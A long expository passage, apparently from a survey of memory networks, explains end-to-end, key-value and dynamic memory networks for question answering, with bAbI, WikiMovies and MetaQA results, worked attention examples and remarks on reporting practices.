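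In *adjacent* sharing, each hop's output embedding is also the next hop's input embedding. B equals the first input embedding and W equals the last output embedding, which leaves four matrices. W therefore uses the same vector for "office" as an answer that "office" contributes when the last hop reads it. Reading a statement at the last hop directly raises the scores of its words, which helps when the answer is a word in the final supporting fact.

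Adjacent sharing also makes it easy for the network to read the same statement twice. A statement that gets most of the attention in hop 1 adds its output vector to the query, and hop 2 then compares the query with that same vector. The inner product of a vector with itself is never negative, so this can only raise the statement's score. In the worked example, the first statement would be represented in hop 2 by "Joe 4" and would easily score highest. The network can learn to avoid this, for instance by giving the journey to the office an output vector of "Joe 5, office 4".

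In *layer-wise* sharing, every hop uses the same A and C, as in the worked example where hop 2 rereads the first statement. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found it useful to add a learned matrix H that changes the query between hops, u′ = Hu + o. If H turned "milk 3" into "milk −3", the first statement would score only 0.64 at hop 2, and the journey to the office would get a weight of 0.94. H can thus cancel the part of the question that the network has already handled.

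A layer-wise network is a kind of recurrent network, with u as its hidden state. It takes one step per hop, whereas an ordinary recurrent network takes one step per word.

### Encoding word order and time

To preserve word order, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used *position encoding*, which multiplies each number in a word's embedding by a factor before adding the words together. For the k-th number of the j-th word, in a sentence of J words with embeddings of d numbers, the factor is

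l = (1 − j/J) − (k/d)(1 − 2j/J)

Numbers near the start of the embedding count more for early words, and numbers near the end count more for late words. With 20 numbers per embedding, the formula multiplies the first number in John's embedding by 0.65 and the last by 0.33 in "John saw David". In "David saw John", the factors for John are 0.05 and 1, so the two sentences have different vectors.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used this pair of sentences to explain the formula to the reviewers of their conference paper. One reviewer thought the encoding was inelegant and close to hand-coding features, and suggested reading each sentence with a recurrent network. The researchers replied that bAbI had too little data to train one.

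For the order of the statements, the network adds a learned vector to each one:

mᵢ = Σⱼ A xᵢⱼ + T_A(i)

The output vector gets a similar addition, T_C(i). The index i counts backwards from the question, so T_A(1) always belongs to the latest statement. The 2014 network had compared the ages of statements in pairs, a method that would not fit easily into the new design. The memory held only the 50 most recent sentences, so it left out the beginning of longer stories.

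With a separate vector for each of 50 positions, the network can overfit to coincidences in the training stories, such as a fact that happens to sit seven places from the end. To discourage this, Sukhbaatar and colleagues inserted empty memories at random during training, about one for every ten sentences. The empty memories shift the positions of the sentences around them, so the network has to rely more on the order of the statements than on their exact positions.

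### Starting without the softmax

Even with these encodings, the network often got stuck during training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore tried a *linear start*, first training the network without the softmax in its hops and using the raw scores as weights. When the error on held-out training questions stopped falling, they put the softmax back and continued training.

Linear start helped most on basic induction (task 16), which involves guessing an animal's color from that of another of its kind. With 1,000 training questions, it reduced the error from 52.1% to 1.6%. Without linear start, the network still got 48.6% wrong when trained on ten times as much data. With linear start and the larger training set, the error was 0.1%.

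A shortage of data therefore can't explain the failure. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attributed it to local minima, parameter settings where every small change increases the penalty even though much better settings exist. The gradient formula suggests why removing the softmax helps. Without it, the correction to a score is no longer multiplied by the statement's weight, so a statement the network is ignoring can still receive a full correction.

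The next table shows the errors as the training techniques are added one at a time. All the networks have three hops and adjacent sharing. They were trained on 1,000 questions per task, except those in the last column.

| Version | Three facts (task 3) | Word order (task 4) | Induction (task 16) | Mean of 20 tasks | Mean with 10,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word embeddings | 71.0% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 25.1% | 15.4% |
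| With position encoding | 64.2% | 3.8% | 52.1% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| And linear start | 58.8% | 11.6% | 1.6% | 16.3% | 7.2% |
| And random empty memories | 40.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 6.6% |
| And one network for all tasks | 21.9% | 13.4% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 7.5% |

Position encoding improved results on tasks that depend on word order, as expected. Adding empty memories at random helped most on three-fact questions, which have the longest stories. Training a single network on all 20 tasks, with 50 numbers per embedding instead of 20, then nearly halved the error on those questions, perhaps because the network learned steps on simpler tasks that three-fact questions also require. The figures for task 4 rise and fall for no obvious reason, which suggests that differences of several points on a single task can be due to chance in training.

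### Results with and without labels

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their network with three others. The extended memory network of Weston and colleagues learned from fact labels, while an LSTM and a version of the 2014 network that replaced the labels with a word-overlap rule did not. Under this rule, any statement that shares a word with the question can be the first fact, and any statement that shares a word with both the first fact and the answer can be the second.

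| Model | Fact labels | Mean error, 1,000 questions | Three facts, 1,000 questions | Mean error, 10,000 questions | Three facts, 10,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended 2014 network | Yes | 6.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| End-to-end, one network per task | No | 13.9% | 40.3% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| End-to-end, one network for all tasks | No | 12.4% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Word-overlap rule | No | 40.2% | 76.4% | 39.2% | 79.5% |
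| LSTM | No | 51.3% | 80.0% | 36.4% | 83.1% |

The network learned more than word overlap. With the rule, ten times as much data reduced the mean error by only one point, since more examples don't make a poor rule more accurate. On yes/no questions, the rule had a 51% error rate, about the same as guessing, because it looks for a statement that contains the answer, and "yes" doesn't occur in the story.

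The labels made the largest difference on three-fact questions. With 1,000 training questions, the end-to-end network got at least 21.9% of them wrong, while the network with labels got none wrong. With 10,000, the gap shrank to a few percentage points. More data could therefore make up for much of the missing labels, at least in a simulated world where more examples are easy to generate.

This comparison also mixes labels with differences in design, because the extended 2014 network had n-grams, a nonlinear score and a variable number of hops. The first version of the paper contains a better test, in which Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their own network with fact labels by forcing each hop to put all its weight on the correct statement. With position encoding but not the other devices, the network had a mean error of 16.6% with labels and 18.6% without. The gain was small, and the error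 was still far above the extended 2014 network's 6.7%, so much of the 2014 network's lead came from its design.

The small average gain combines large improvements on some tasks with large losses on others. Labels reduced the error on the tasks with the longest chains, from 57.7% to 14.7% on three-fact questions and from 52.2% to 0.3% on induction. But they raised it from 10.3% to 38.0% on questions about size and from 15.2% to 34.8% on questions with uncertain facts ("Bill is either in the school or the park"). Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested that a network free to spread its weight can find more efficient solutions than the labelled ones. Part of the difference arose because they averaged the answers of ten networks in the runs without labels but used a single network in the runs with them.

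A reviewer objected to the claim that dropping the labels made the model usable in "more realistic" settings, since bAbI itself is unrealistic. Sukhbaatar and colleagues agreed to soften it, and the published paper refers to "a wider range of settings" instead.

### What a third hop adds

Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured the effect of chaining by training networks with one, two and three hops on all tasks together, using position encoding and linear start. The errors below are from training on 1,000 questions per task.

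| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: one supporting fact | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 2: two supporting facts | 62.0% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| 3: three supporting facts | 76.9% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| 15: basic deduction | 46.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 16: basic induction | 47.4% | 51.3% | 3.5% |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 25.8% | 15.6% | 13.3% |

As expected from the design of the tasks, the second hop helped greatly with two-fact questions and deduction but made almost no difference to one-fact questions.

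The third hop reduced the mean error by 2.3 points. Induction accounts for all of that, because its error fell by 47.8 points, which lowers the average of 20 tasks by 2.4. The third hop didn't help on three-fact questions. Even with 10,000 training questions, it reduced the error only from 15.8% to 14.0%. One possible reason is that a soft selection can combine two statements in one hop, so the number of hops doesn't have to equal the number of facts.

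The same architecture also improved with extra hops on ordinary text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used it to predict the next word of news articles and Wikipedia pages, storing each of the last 100 words in its own slot. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Going from two hops to seven reduced perplexity from 121 to 114 on the news text and from 187 to 147 on Wikipedia. LSTMs scored 115 and 154. Some hops concentrated on the most recent words, while others spread their weight over the whole memory. Reviewers considered the lead over the LSTMs small and asked for significance tests, but perplexity fell steadily with more hops on both collections.

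### Path finding solved, induction lost

The standard networks still failed positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000 training questions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then borrowed an idea from the Neural Reasoner and set negative numbers in the query to zero after each hop, which makes the network nonlinear. They also used 100 numbers per embedding and layer-wise sharing. This larger network reduced the path-finding error from 66.5% to 2.3% and the positional-reasoning error from 40.7% to 18.6%. Its mean error of 4.2% was close to the 3.2% of the network with labels, which had failed both tasks with higher errors than the larger network.

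The result qualifies the idea that path finding requires a network to rewrite its stored statements, because the end-to-end network never rewrites them either. But it has separate output vectors, so it could store "The den is east of the hallway" with an output vector that represents the way from the hallway to the den.

On induction, the larger network got 51.8% wrong, even with linear start. All the layer-wise networks in both versions of the paper failed this task, with errors between 46.9% and 51.8%, while three-hop networks with adjacent sharing and linear start solved it. This is probably because each step of an induction question requires finding something different: the animal's kind, another animal of that kind, and that animal's color. Layer-wise sharing makes all three steps use the same embeddings.

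Layer-wise sharing may have helped with path finding. In the first version of the paper, a layer-wise network without the nonlinearity got 25.6% of the routes wrong, against 64.9% with adjacent sharing. No network in either version solved both tasks.

### The best of ten runs

The network's parameters start as random numbers, and on some tasks its success depended heavily on those starting values. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained every bAbI network ten times and reported the run with the lowest error on the training questions. Each task had its own network, so a full set of results took 200 training runs.

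Choosing by training error doesn't leak information from the test questions. One reviewer suspected that other choices, such as which encodings to use, had relied on the test set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues answered that they had made these choices using a held-out tenth of the training data, and that runs that did well on it also did well on the test set.

The reported figures therefore reflect what ten attempts can achieve, and a typical single run would do worse by an unknown amount. Training error is a good guide to which runs do well, which suggests that the bad runs fail to learn even the training questions. This points to local minima more than to overfitting.

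A model's best run can have a much lower error than its average run. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) lists the mean and best error over ten runs for several models with 10,000 bAbI questions per task. The differentiable neural computer, which learns to write to its memory as well as read from it, had a mean error of 12.8% and a best of 3.8%, while an LSTM had a mean of 27.3% and a best of 25.2%. If the end-to-end network varied as much as the differentiable neural computer, a typical run would have had several times the published error.

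The practice also became a convention. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* reports the best of ten runs for each task, chosen on held-out questions, and cites previous work as the reason. In their first version, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had instead averaged the answer probabilities of all ten networks. Averaging gave a mean error of 12.9% with 1,000 questions, compared with 13.9% for the best single run of the same design, and it doesn't depend on picking a lucky run.

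### Where the network looked

Because every hop produces a weight for every statement, anyone can print out which statements the network read. Sukhbaatar and colleagues published these weights for one example of each task. For "Where is the milk?", a two-fact question that the network answered correctly with "hallway", they were:

| Hop | John dropped the milk | John took the milk (supporting fact) | Sandra returned to the bathroom | John moved to the hallway (supporting fact) | Mary returned to the bedroom |
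| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The highest weights at the three hops were 0.88, 1.00 and 1.00, and the statements that received them included both supporting facts. The network had no labels identifying these facts. It also gave more weight to the statement with "took" than to the older one with "dropped", although both mention John and the milk.

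Hops 1 and 2 read the same fact. The network always makes three hops, even when two would be enough, and adjacent sharing makes it more likely to read the same fact again. The number of hops can therefore exceed the number of reasoning steps. In an example with only one supporting fact, "Who gave the apple to Jeff?", all three hops read "Fred handed the apple to Jeff", with weights of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98.

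The induction example uses all three hops. To find Greg's color, the network read "Greg is a frog" (0.76), then "Brian is a frog" (0.98), then "Brian is yellow" (1.00), and answered "yellow". Networks with one or two hops could not do the task, as their error rates show.

In other examples, the attention weights match the labelled facts less closely. In one story, Sandra picks up an apple, drops it and takes it again, and the question is how many objects she is carrying. The network correctly answered "one", but the weight on "Sandra dropped the apple", one of the three labelled facts, never exceeded 0.12. The network may have found a way to answer that hardly uses this fact. Researchers later disputed whether attention weights explain a model's answers at all.

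The two wrong answers in the published set have different causes. When asked whether a triangle was above a red square, the network divided its weight between the two statements it needed but failed to combine them, and answered "no" instead of "yes". In the path-finding example, all three hops put a weight of 1.00 on "The hallway is north of the kitchen", which was not on the route. The network answered "north, north", but the correct path was south and then west.

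## Reading knowledge bases and documents (2014–2016)

Scoring every statement at every hop takes little computation for a story of 50 sentences, but it was slow when Weston and colleagues also tried it in 2014 on a memory of 14 million statements. Each statement was a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (milne, authored, winnie-the-pooh), which a program called ReVerb had extracted from web pages. The network learned from questions paired with triples, and from 35 million pairs of questions with the same meaning, such as "Who wrote the Winnie the Pooh books?" and "Who is poohs creator?"

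In the test, the network re-ranked answers that other systems had returned and people had marked right or wrong. It selected only one fact per question, so it did no chaining. Results were scored by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned, and has a maximum of 1. The network scored 0.72 with embeddings alone. Adding a count of the words shared by the question and the statement, which embeddings capture poorly, raised the score to 0.82.

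Weston and colleagues sped up the search with *hashing*, which sorts the statements into buckets in advance so that the network scores only those that share a bucket with the question. One version had a bucket for each word and put each statement into the buckets of all its words. The other grouped the learned word embeddings into 1,000 clusters and had a bucket for each cluster, so a question containing "wrote" could retrieve a statement containing "authored" if the two words were in the same cluster.

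| Statements scored | Number per question | Speedup | F1, embeddings | F1, with word matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 14 million | none | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Same word | 13,000 | 1,000 times | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Same word cluster | 177,000 | 80 times | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Word hashing lowered the best score by 0.14 because it discards every right answer that shares no word with the question. Cluster hashing lowered it by only 0.02.

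Weston and colleagues also combined this network with the one trained on simulated stories, using whichever answer scored higher. After a story about Fred and the milk, the combined system correctly said that the milk was in the office and answered "Where does milk come from?" with "milk come from cow". It answered "What does milk taste like?" with "milk taste like milk", which matches the question almost word for word but doesn't answer it.

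### One fact among millions

In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) built a larger test, SimpleQuestions, from Freebase, a database of facts that volunteers collected and checked. They collected 108,442 questions by showing people one fact at a time and asking them to write a question about it. The answer to "What do Jamaican people speak?", for example, is the missing object in (jamaica, language_spoken, ?). One fact is enough to answer each question, but the system has to find it among more than 10 million.

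The network first filtered Freebase by matching word sequences in the question to the names of entities (people, places, works and other things). It kept a few of the matches and took all facts about those entities as candidates, then ranked the candidates by how similar their embeddings were to the question's. The right fact was among the candidates for about 86% of the questions, and the best networks ranked it first for 62% to 63%. The filter therefore caused about 14 percentage points of the error, and the ranking about 24.

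How a database stores its facts affects how many hops a question needs. Freebase often connects two entities through an intermediate node, for instance to record when a relationship held. Bordes and colleagues merged each such pair of links into one direct fact. In WebQuestions, an older collection of about 5,800 questions, this raised the share answerable with a single fact from about 65% to 86%.

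They also added the ReVerb triples to the memory of a network trained on Freebase, without retraining it. The network picked a correct triple for 67% of ReVerb questions, compared with 72% for the 2014 network, which had trained on that data. New facts can thus be added to a separate memory, even from a source that is organized differently. But accuracy fell to 52% when the network was trained without paraphrased questions.

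Filtering by name works well on SimpleQuestions because every question names the subject of its fact. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks*, Chandar, Ahn and colleagues (2016) looked for a filter that would also work when the question and the fact share no words. They selected the facts whose vectors had the largest inner products with the question's vector, and applied the softmax only to those. On a reduced memory of 108,442 facts, keeping the top 10 gave 62.2% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for a softmax over all the facts. However, finding the exact top 10 still requires computing every inner product. Grouping the facts into clusters and searching only some of them cut the number of facts scored to about a fifth, but accuracy fell to 53.1% at best.

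Memory systems for language-model agents still narrow the search this way. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a store in which each general record lists the positions of more detailed records below it. The search moves down layer by layer and scores only the records under those it has selected. *H-Mem+* (2026) analyzes this type of index mathematically. Like choosing the wrong bucket, skipping the right record near the top puts everything below it out of reach.

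### What a slot should hold

A triple fits directly into a memory slot, but a book or an article has to be divided up first. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) compared ways of doing this on their Children's Book Test. Each question consists of 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and a 21st with one word missing, which the system picks from ten candidates. In one passage, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher that Mr. Cropper is hostile to women teachers, but Cropper later treats her politely. The 21st sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." A reader needs the earlier sentences to know that the answer is Baxter.

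Hill and colleagues tried slots that held single words, whole sentences, or *windows* of five words centered on each occurrence of a candidate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by type of missing word.

| Method | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| LSTM | 41.8% | 56.0% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Word slots | 43.1% | 56.2% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
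| Sentence slots | 31.8% | 30.5% | 50.2% | 32.6% |
| Window slots | 49.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| Window slots, self-supervised | 66.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

Among the memory networks, those with sentence slots scored lowest in every column, although sentence slots had worked on bAbI. The book sentences average about 23 words, so summing a sentence's word embeddings probably blurs several events together. Window slots did best on names. The LSTM did better on verbs and prepositions, which depend mostly on the neighboring words. Extra hops helped only with word slots, so the other versions used one hop.

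The last row comes from *self-supervision*, in which the network produces its own labels for supporting facts. The correct answer is known during training, so the network collects all windows centered on that word and labels the one it currently scores highest as the supporting fact. If a window around another candidate scores higher, training adjusts the embeddings to reverse the order. Self-supervision raised accuracy on names from 49.3% to 66.6%. Labelling the window with the greatest weighted word overlap worked almost as well, but picking one of the windows at random did not.

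The method finds only facts that contain the answer, so it could not label "Joe left the milk", the first fact in the milk story. It replaces human labels only for questions that need one supporting fact, not a chain of them.

The network was trained with hard selection but did better at test time with soft selection, which adds up the weights of all windows around each candidate. Hill and colleagues measured this on a second test, filling in a name missing from the summary of a CNN news article. The network scored 66.8% with soft selection and 62.0% with hard selection. Without self-supervision, it scored 60.6%.

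A memory can also store text at two levels, as sentences and as words. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks for Answer Selection on Unknown Words*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2016) used the sentence level to find the four most relevant sentences, then weighted the individual words in them. They tested the model on 24,000 questions about simulated ticket and hotel bookings, where most answers were names or numbers absent from the training data. It averaged 4.2 errors, compared with 225.6 for an ordinary memory network.

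### Keys for matching, values for answering

A window around a name is useful for matching a question, but the answer is usually just the name. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) therefore gave each slot two pieces of text, a *key* to compare with the question and a *value* to read. The end-to-end network already had two vectors per statement, but both encoded the same words, whereas the designer of a key-value network can choose different words for the key and the value.

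Before the first hop, an index collects the slots whose key shares at least one word with the question. It ignores words that occur 1,000 times or more. The network embeds the question x as q = AΦ(x), where Φ turns text into a list of word features and A is a learned matrix. Scoring and reading then work as in the end-to-end network, except that the network scores the N keys the index found and averages their values:

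pᵢ = softmax(q · AΦ(kᵢ))

o = Σᵢ pᵢ AΦ(vᵢ)

For the next hop, the network adds what it read to the question and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix:

q₂ = R₁(q + o)

The model compares q₂ with the same N keys, reads again, and continues for a fixed number of hops, with a different matrix R each time. The answer is the candidate y with the highest inner product between the final query and BΦ(y), where B is another learned embedding matrix. All the matrices are trained from questions and answers alone. R resembles the matrix H of the layer-wise end-to-end network, which acts only on the old query, but R also acts on the value just read.

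Miller and colleagues tried several kinds of keys and values:

| Source | Key | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triple | Blade Runner, directed_by | Ridley Scott |
| Reversed triple | Ridley Scott, !directed_by | Blade Runner |
| Sentence | The whole sentence | The same sentence |
| Window | Seven words around an entity | The entity in the center |
| Window with title | The same words and the article's title | The article's title |

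The exclamation mark means that a relation is reversed. Storing each triple in both directions lets the network answer "What did Ridley Scott direct?" as well as "Who directed Blade Runner?" The title helps with questions such as "What did Harrison Ford star in?", because the words around "Harrison Ford" in an article may not include the name of the film. Adding the title gives the network a link from the passage to the film that it would otherwise have to find.

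### The same questions from three sources

Miller and colleagues created WikiMovies, which has about 100,000 questions about films, to measure how much accuracy a system loses by reading text instead of a database. A system can search a knowledge base built from two film databases, the opening sections of about 17,000 Wikipedia articles, or triples that language-analysis software extracted from those articles. They kept only database facts whose entities also appear in the articles, so that missing information would not determine the result. Scores are the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked answer is correct.

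| Method | Documents | Extracted triples | Knowledge base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings without a memory | 54.4% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory network | 69.9% | 63.4% | 78.5% |
| Key-value memory network | 76.2% | 68.3% | 93.9% |

The model in the top row learned to associate questions with answers and consulted no source. It still answered over half of the questions correctly, so those questions don't test reading. Separating keys from values improved on the plain memory network with every source, and most with the knowledge base. The extracted triples gave worse results than the articles they came from. Only 56% of their subject–object pairs matched the original knowledge base, and a network can't recover facts that were extracted incorrectly.

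The choice of slot mattered even more than the separation of keys from values. A key-value network that read documents through sentence slots answered 52.4% of held-out questions correctly, about the same as reading nothing. Using windows of words instead of sentences raised this to 66.8%, and adding titles raised it to 74.1%. Giving the word in the center of the window its own embedding raised it to 76.9%.

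Watanabe, Dhingra and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension*, pointed out that the title method relies on knowing in advance that film titles are often the answer. Their system did not use that method and read the articles it retrieved with a recurrent network. It got 81.0% on the documents when it filtered articles only by matching entity names, which can confuse the film *Love Story* with any mention of a love story. With a second network trained to rank the articles, it reached 85.8%.

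Miller and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap between 93.9% and 76.2% by turning the knowledge base into artificial articles. Writing every fact of a given type with the same sentence pattern lowered accuracy to 82.9%, a drop of more than half the gap, although no information was missing. Varying the patterns lowered it to 80.0%. With a single pattern per fact type, replacing film names with "it" gave 76.0%, and joining facts with conjunctions gave 74.0%. All these changes together gave 72.5%, below the result on real Wikipedia text.

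The design also helped on WikiQA, where a system ranks sentences from Wikipedia by how well they answer a question. Miller and colleagues used windows as keys and full sentences as values. Mean average precision, which is 1 when all correct sentences come first, was 0.707, up from 0.517 with a plain memory network.

### A second fact that the filter removes

WikiMovies questions need only one fact, so these results provide little evidence about chaining. The key-value design is limited on questions that need two facts, because it filters the slots only once, using the words of the question, and repeats only the scoring and reading.

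This example uses four slots and invented vectors for the question "What else did the director of Blade Runner make?" The query has a 2 for Blade Runner and a 2 for directed_by, and each key has a 1 for its entity and a 1 for its relation.

| Key | Value | Passes the filter | Weight at hop 1 | Weight at hop 2 | Weight at hop 2 without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blade Runner, directed_by | Ridley Scott | Yes | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
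| Blade Runner, release_year | 1982 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Blade Runner, starred_actors | Harrison Ford | Yes | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Ridley Scott, !directed_by | Alien | No | none | none | 0.98 |

Hop 1 works as intended. The inner products are 4, 2 and 2, and if the value of the top slot is "Ridley Scott 4", the network reads 3.15 for Ridley Scott. Suppose R₁ then removes the film from the query and reverses the relation, which gives "Ridley Scott 3.15, !directed_by 2". The fourth slot would match this query best, with a score of 5.15, but its key shares no word with the question, so it isn't among the candidates. The three candidate slots all score 0, and since the weights must add up to 1, each gets a third. The network therefore reads an equal mixture of Ridley Scott, 1982 and Harrison Ford.

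More hops or better embeddings can't recover the missing slot. The network might still answer "Alien" if training had placed the film's embedding close to Ridley Scott's, but the answer would then come from its parameters rather than its memory. Later retrieval systems avoid this problem by searching again at each hop.

Both facts can pass the filter if the question names an entity from each, as in "who does maggie grace play in taken". In *Enhancing Key-Value Memory Neural Networks for Knowledge Based Question Answering*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2019) argued that the plain query update is then the weak point, because it doesn't remove the part of the question already handled. Their update also used the key just read, so that the network could learn to subtract it, and they added a slot that signals when to stop. F1 on WebQuestions rose from 42.0% to 48.6%. Running the selected keys as a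 formal database query raised it to 54.6%.

Another remedy is to put more facts in memory. In *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017) extended WikiMovies with questions that need two or three facts to create MetaQA. For the key-value network, they filled the memory with every fact within three links of the entity in the question, which guaranteed that the memory contained the answer.

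| Method | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings without a memory | 54.4% | 29.1% | 28.9% |
| Key-value memory network | 95.8% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' network | 97.5% | 89.9% | 62.5% |
| Following relations | 96.2% | 81.1% | 72.3% |

On questions that needed two or three facts, the key-value network did worse than a model with no memory. The filter can't be the cause here, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the large number of relevant facts was. Their network did much better by scoring each possible answer on the paths that connect it to the entity in the question.

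The last row of the table comes from *Differentiable Representations For Multihop Inference Rules* (Cohen, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Its system stores each relation as a matrix that maps entities to related ones. It predicts from the question which relations to follow, and multiplies the current set of entities by the corresponding matrices. In the example, one multiplication would lead from Blade Runner to Ridley Scott, and the next from Ridley Scott to his films. Each step considers only facts about the entities just reached, so the system can reach the second fact without loading every nearby fact into memory.

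MetaQA is no longer a difficult test. *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming* (2023) describes a system that combines a language model with logic programs and answers all the test questions correctly after training on 1,000 annotated examples. Those annotations give it more guidance than the question–answer pairs used to train the key-value network.

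## Reading in order, tracking entities and solving the bAbI tasks (2015–2020)

Key-value networks changed what a slot holds, but they still encoded each slot separately. This works for a database, where each fact can stand alone. In a story, a sentence such as "Then he went to the office" is unclear without the sentence before it, and later sentences can make earlier ones out of date. The first memory networks represented order with features for the age or position of each statement. From 2015, researchers also built networks that read the story in order, some of which tracked where each character was. By the end of 2016, one of these networks had passed all 20 bAbI tasks.

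### The dynamic memory network

*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Ondruska et al., 2016) combined a recurrent network with a memory. Its dynamic memory network reads the whole story word by word with a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a recurrent network that learns how much of its state to replace at each step. At the end of each sentence, the network stores a copy of the GRU's current state. Each sentence still has its own slot, but the vector c in that slot also reflects earlier sentences. Another GRU turns the question into a vector q.

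At each hop, the network computes a gate for every sentence, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the sentence it reads:

g = G(c, m, q)

Here m is the result of the previous hop, or q at the first hop. G is a small neural network that takes as input the three vectors and several comparisons between them, such as the element-by-element difference between c and q. Unlike the score in the original 2014 network, G is nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier fact on a sentence's gate can depend on the question.

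A further GRU then goes through the sentences in order and summarizes them:

h(t) = g(t) · GRU(c(t), h(t−1)) + (1 − g(t)) · h(t−1)

A gate of 0 leaves the state h unchanged, so the network skips that sentence. With a gate of 1, the GRU processes the sentence as usual. The last state summarizes the hop, and the network uses it to update m. Unlike a weighted average, this summary depends on the order of the sentences. Kumar and colleagues also added a special vector after the last sentence, and the network stops making hops once the gates select it.

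On bAbI, Kumar and colleagues trained the gates on labelled supporting facts. They first minimised only the gates' error, then added the error in the answer. Replacing the in-order summary with a softmax average worked better, probably because each label points to a single sentence per hop. The bAbI results are therefore weak evidence for the in-order summary.

With 1,000 training questions per task, the network averaged 93.6% accuracy and passed 18 tasks. The extended 2014 network, which also had labels, averaged 93.3% and passed 16. The newer network also passed counting, where accuracy rose from 85% to 96.9%, and lists, where it rose from 91% to 96.5%. Both tasks involve collecting several facts. On three-fact questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%. Kumar and colleagues suspected that the recurrent encoder had trouble with long stories, a problem the older network would have avoided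 by encoding each sentence separately.

They also varied the maximum number of hops:

| Maximum hops | Three supporting facts | Counting | Lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 48.8% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 48.8% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 49.1% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 64.7% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

On three-fact questions, accuracy at two hops was 16.7%, which is what guessing among the six places typically found in a bAbI story would give. Accuracy first rose well above that level at three hops, as expected for questions that require three facts. The further gain at five hops is harder to explain. The network may need an extra hop to select the stop vector, and more hops also give it another chance to find a fact it missed.

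In one published example, the network was asked "Where is the football?" It needed to find "John put down the football" and then John's location at that time, but on the second hop it also mistakenly gave some weight to a sentence about a place where John had been earlier. Kumar and colleagues commented that this "makes some intuitive sense". The milk story poses the same difficulty. Neither the order information in the sentence vectors nor the labels fully prevented the error.

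### Removing the fact labels

The dynamic memory network did much worse without labels marking the supporting facts. Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, trained it on answers alone, with 10,000 questions per task, and it got 36.0% of two-fact questions and 42.2% of three-fact questions wrong. With labels and 1,000 questions per task, the error rates had been 1.8% and 4.8%.

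They suspected two problems in the encoder. It passed information forward only, so a sentence's vector could not reflect anything that came later. Information also had to pass through every word between two supporting facts, which made it hard for the network to learn to connect distant ones. Their new version, DMN+, first encodes each sentence separately, using the position encoding of the end-to-end network. One GRU then runs over the sentence vectors from first to last and another from last to first, and the network adds their results. Two facts ten sentences apart are now ten steps apart instead of sixty or more.

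They made two more changes. They brought back an in-order summary, this time with gates that come from a softmax and add up to 1. They also gave each hop its own weights for updating m and made the update simpler:

m′ = ReLU(W[m; c; q] + b)

In this formula, c is the summary of the current hop, the square brackets join the three vectors end to end, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The table shows the error rates as Xiong and colleagues added the changes one at a time.

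| Version | Two facts | Three facts | Induction | Positional reasoning | Mean of 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, no labels | 36.0% | 42.2% | 55.1% | 39.6% | 11.8% |
| With the new encoder | 0.1% | 19.0% | 45.7% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| And the in-order summary | 0.7% | 9.2% | 47.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| And separate weights per hop (DMN+) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 45.3% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

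Most of the improvement came from the encoder, which supports the diagnosis. The other changes mainly helped on three-fact questions, where order matters most. DMN+ failed only one task, and its mean error was below the best end-to-end network's 4.2%.

Every version, including the original network, answered all path-finding questions correctly. When trained with labels but on only 1,000 questions, the original had answered 34.5% correctly, so more examples helped more than labels on this task. More examples had not been enough for the extended 2014 network, but a recurrent encoder can combine a statement with the ones before it.

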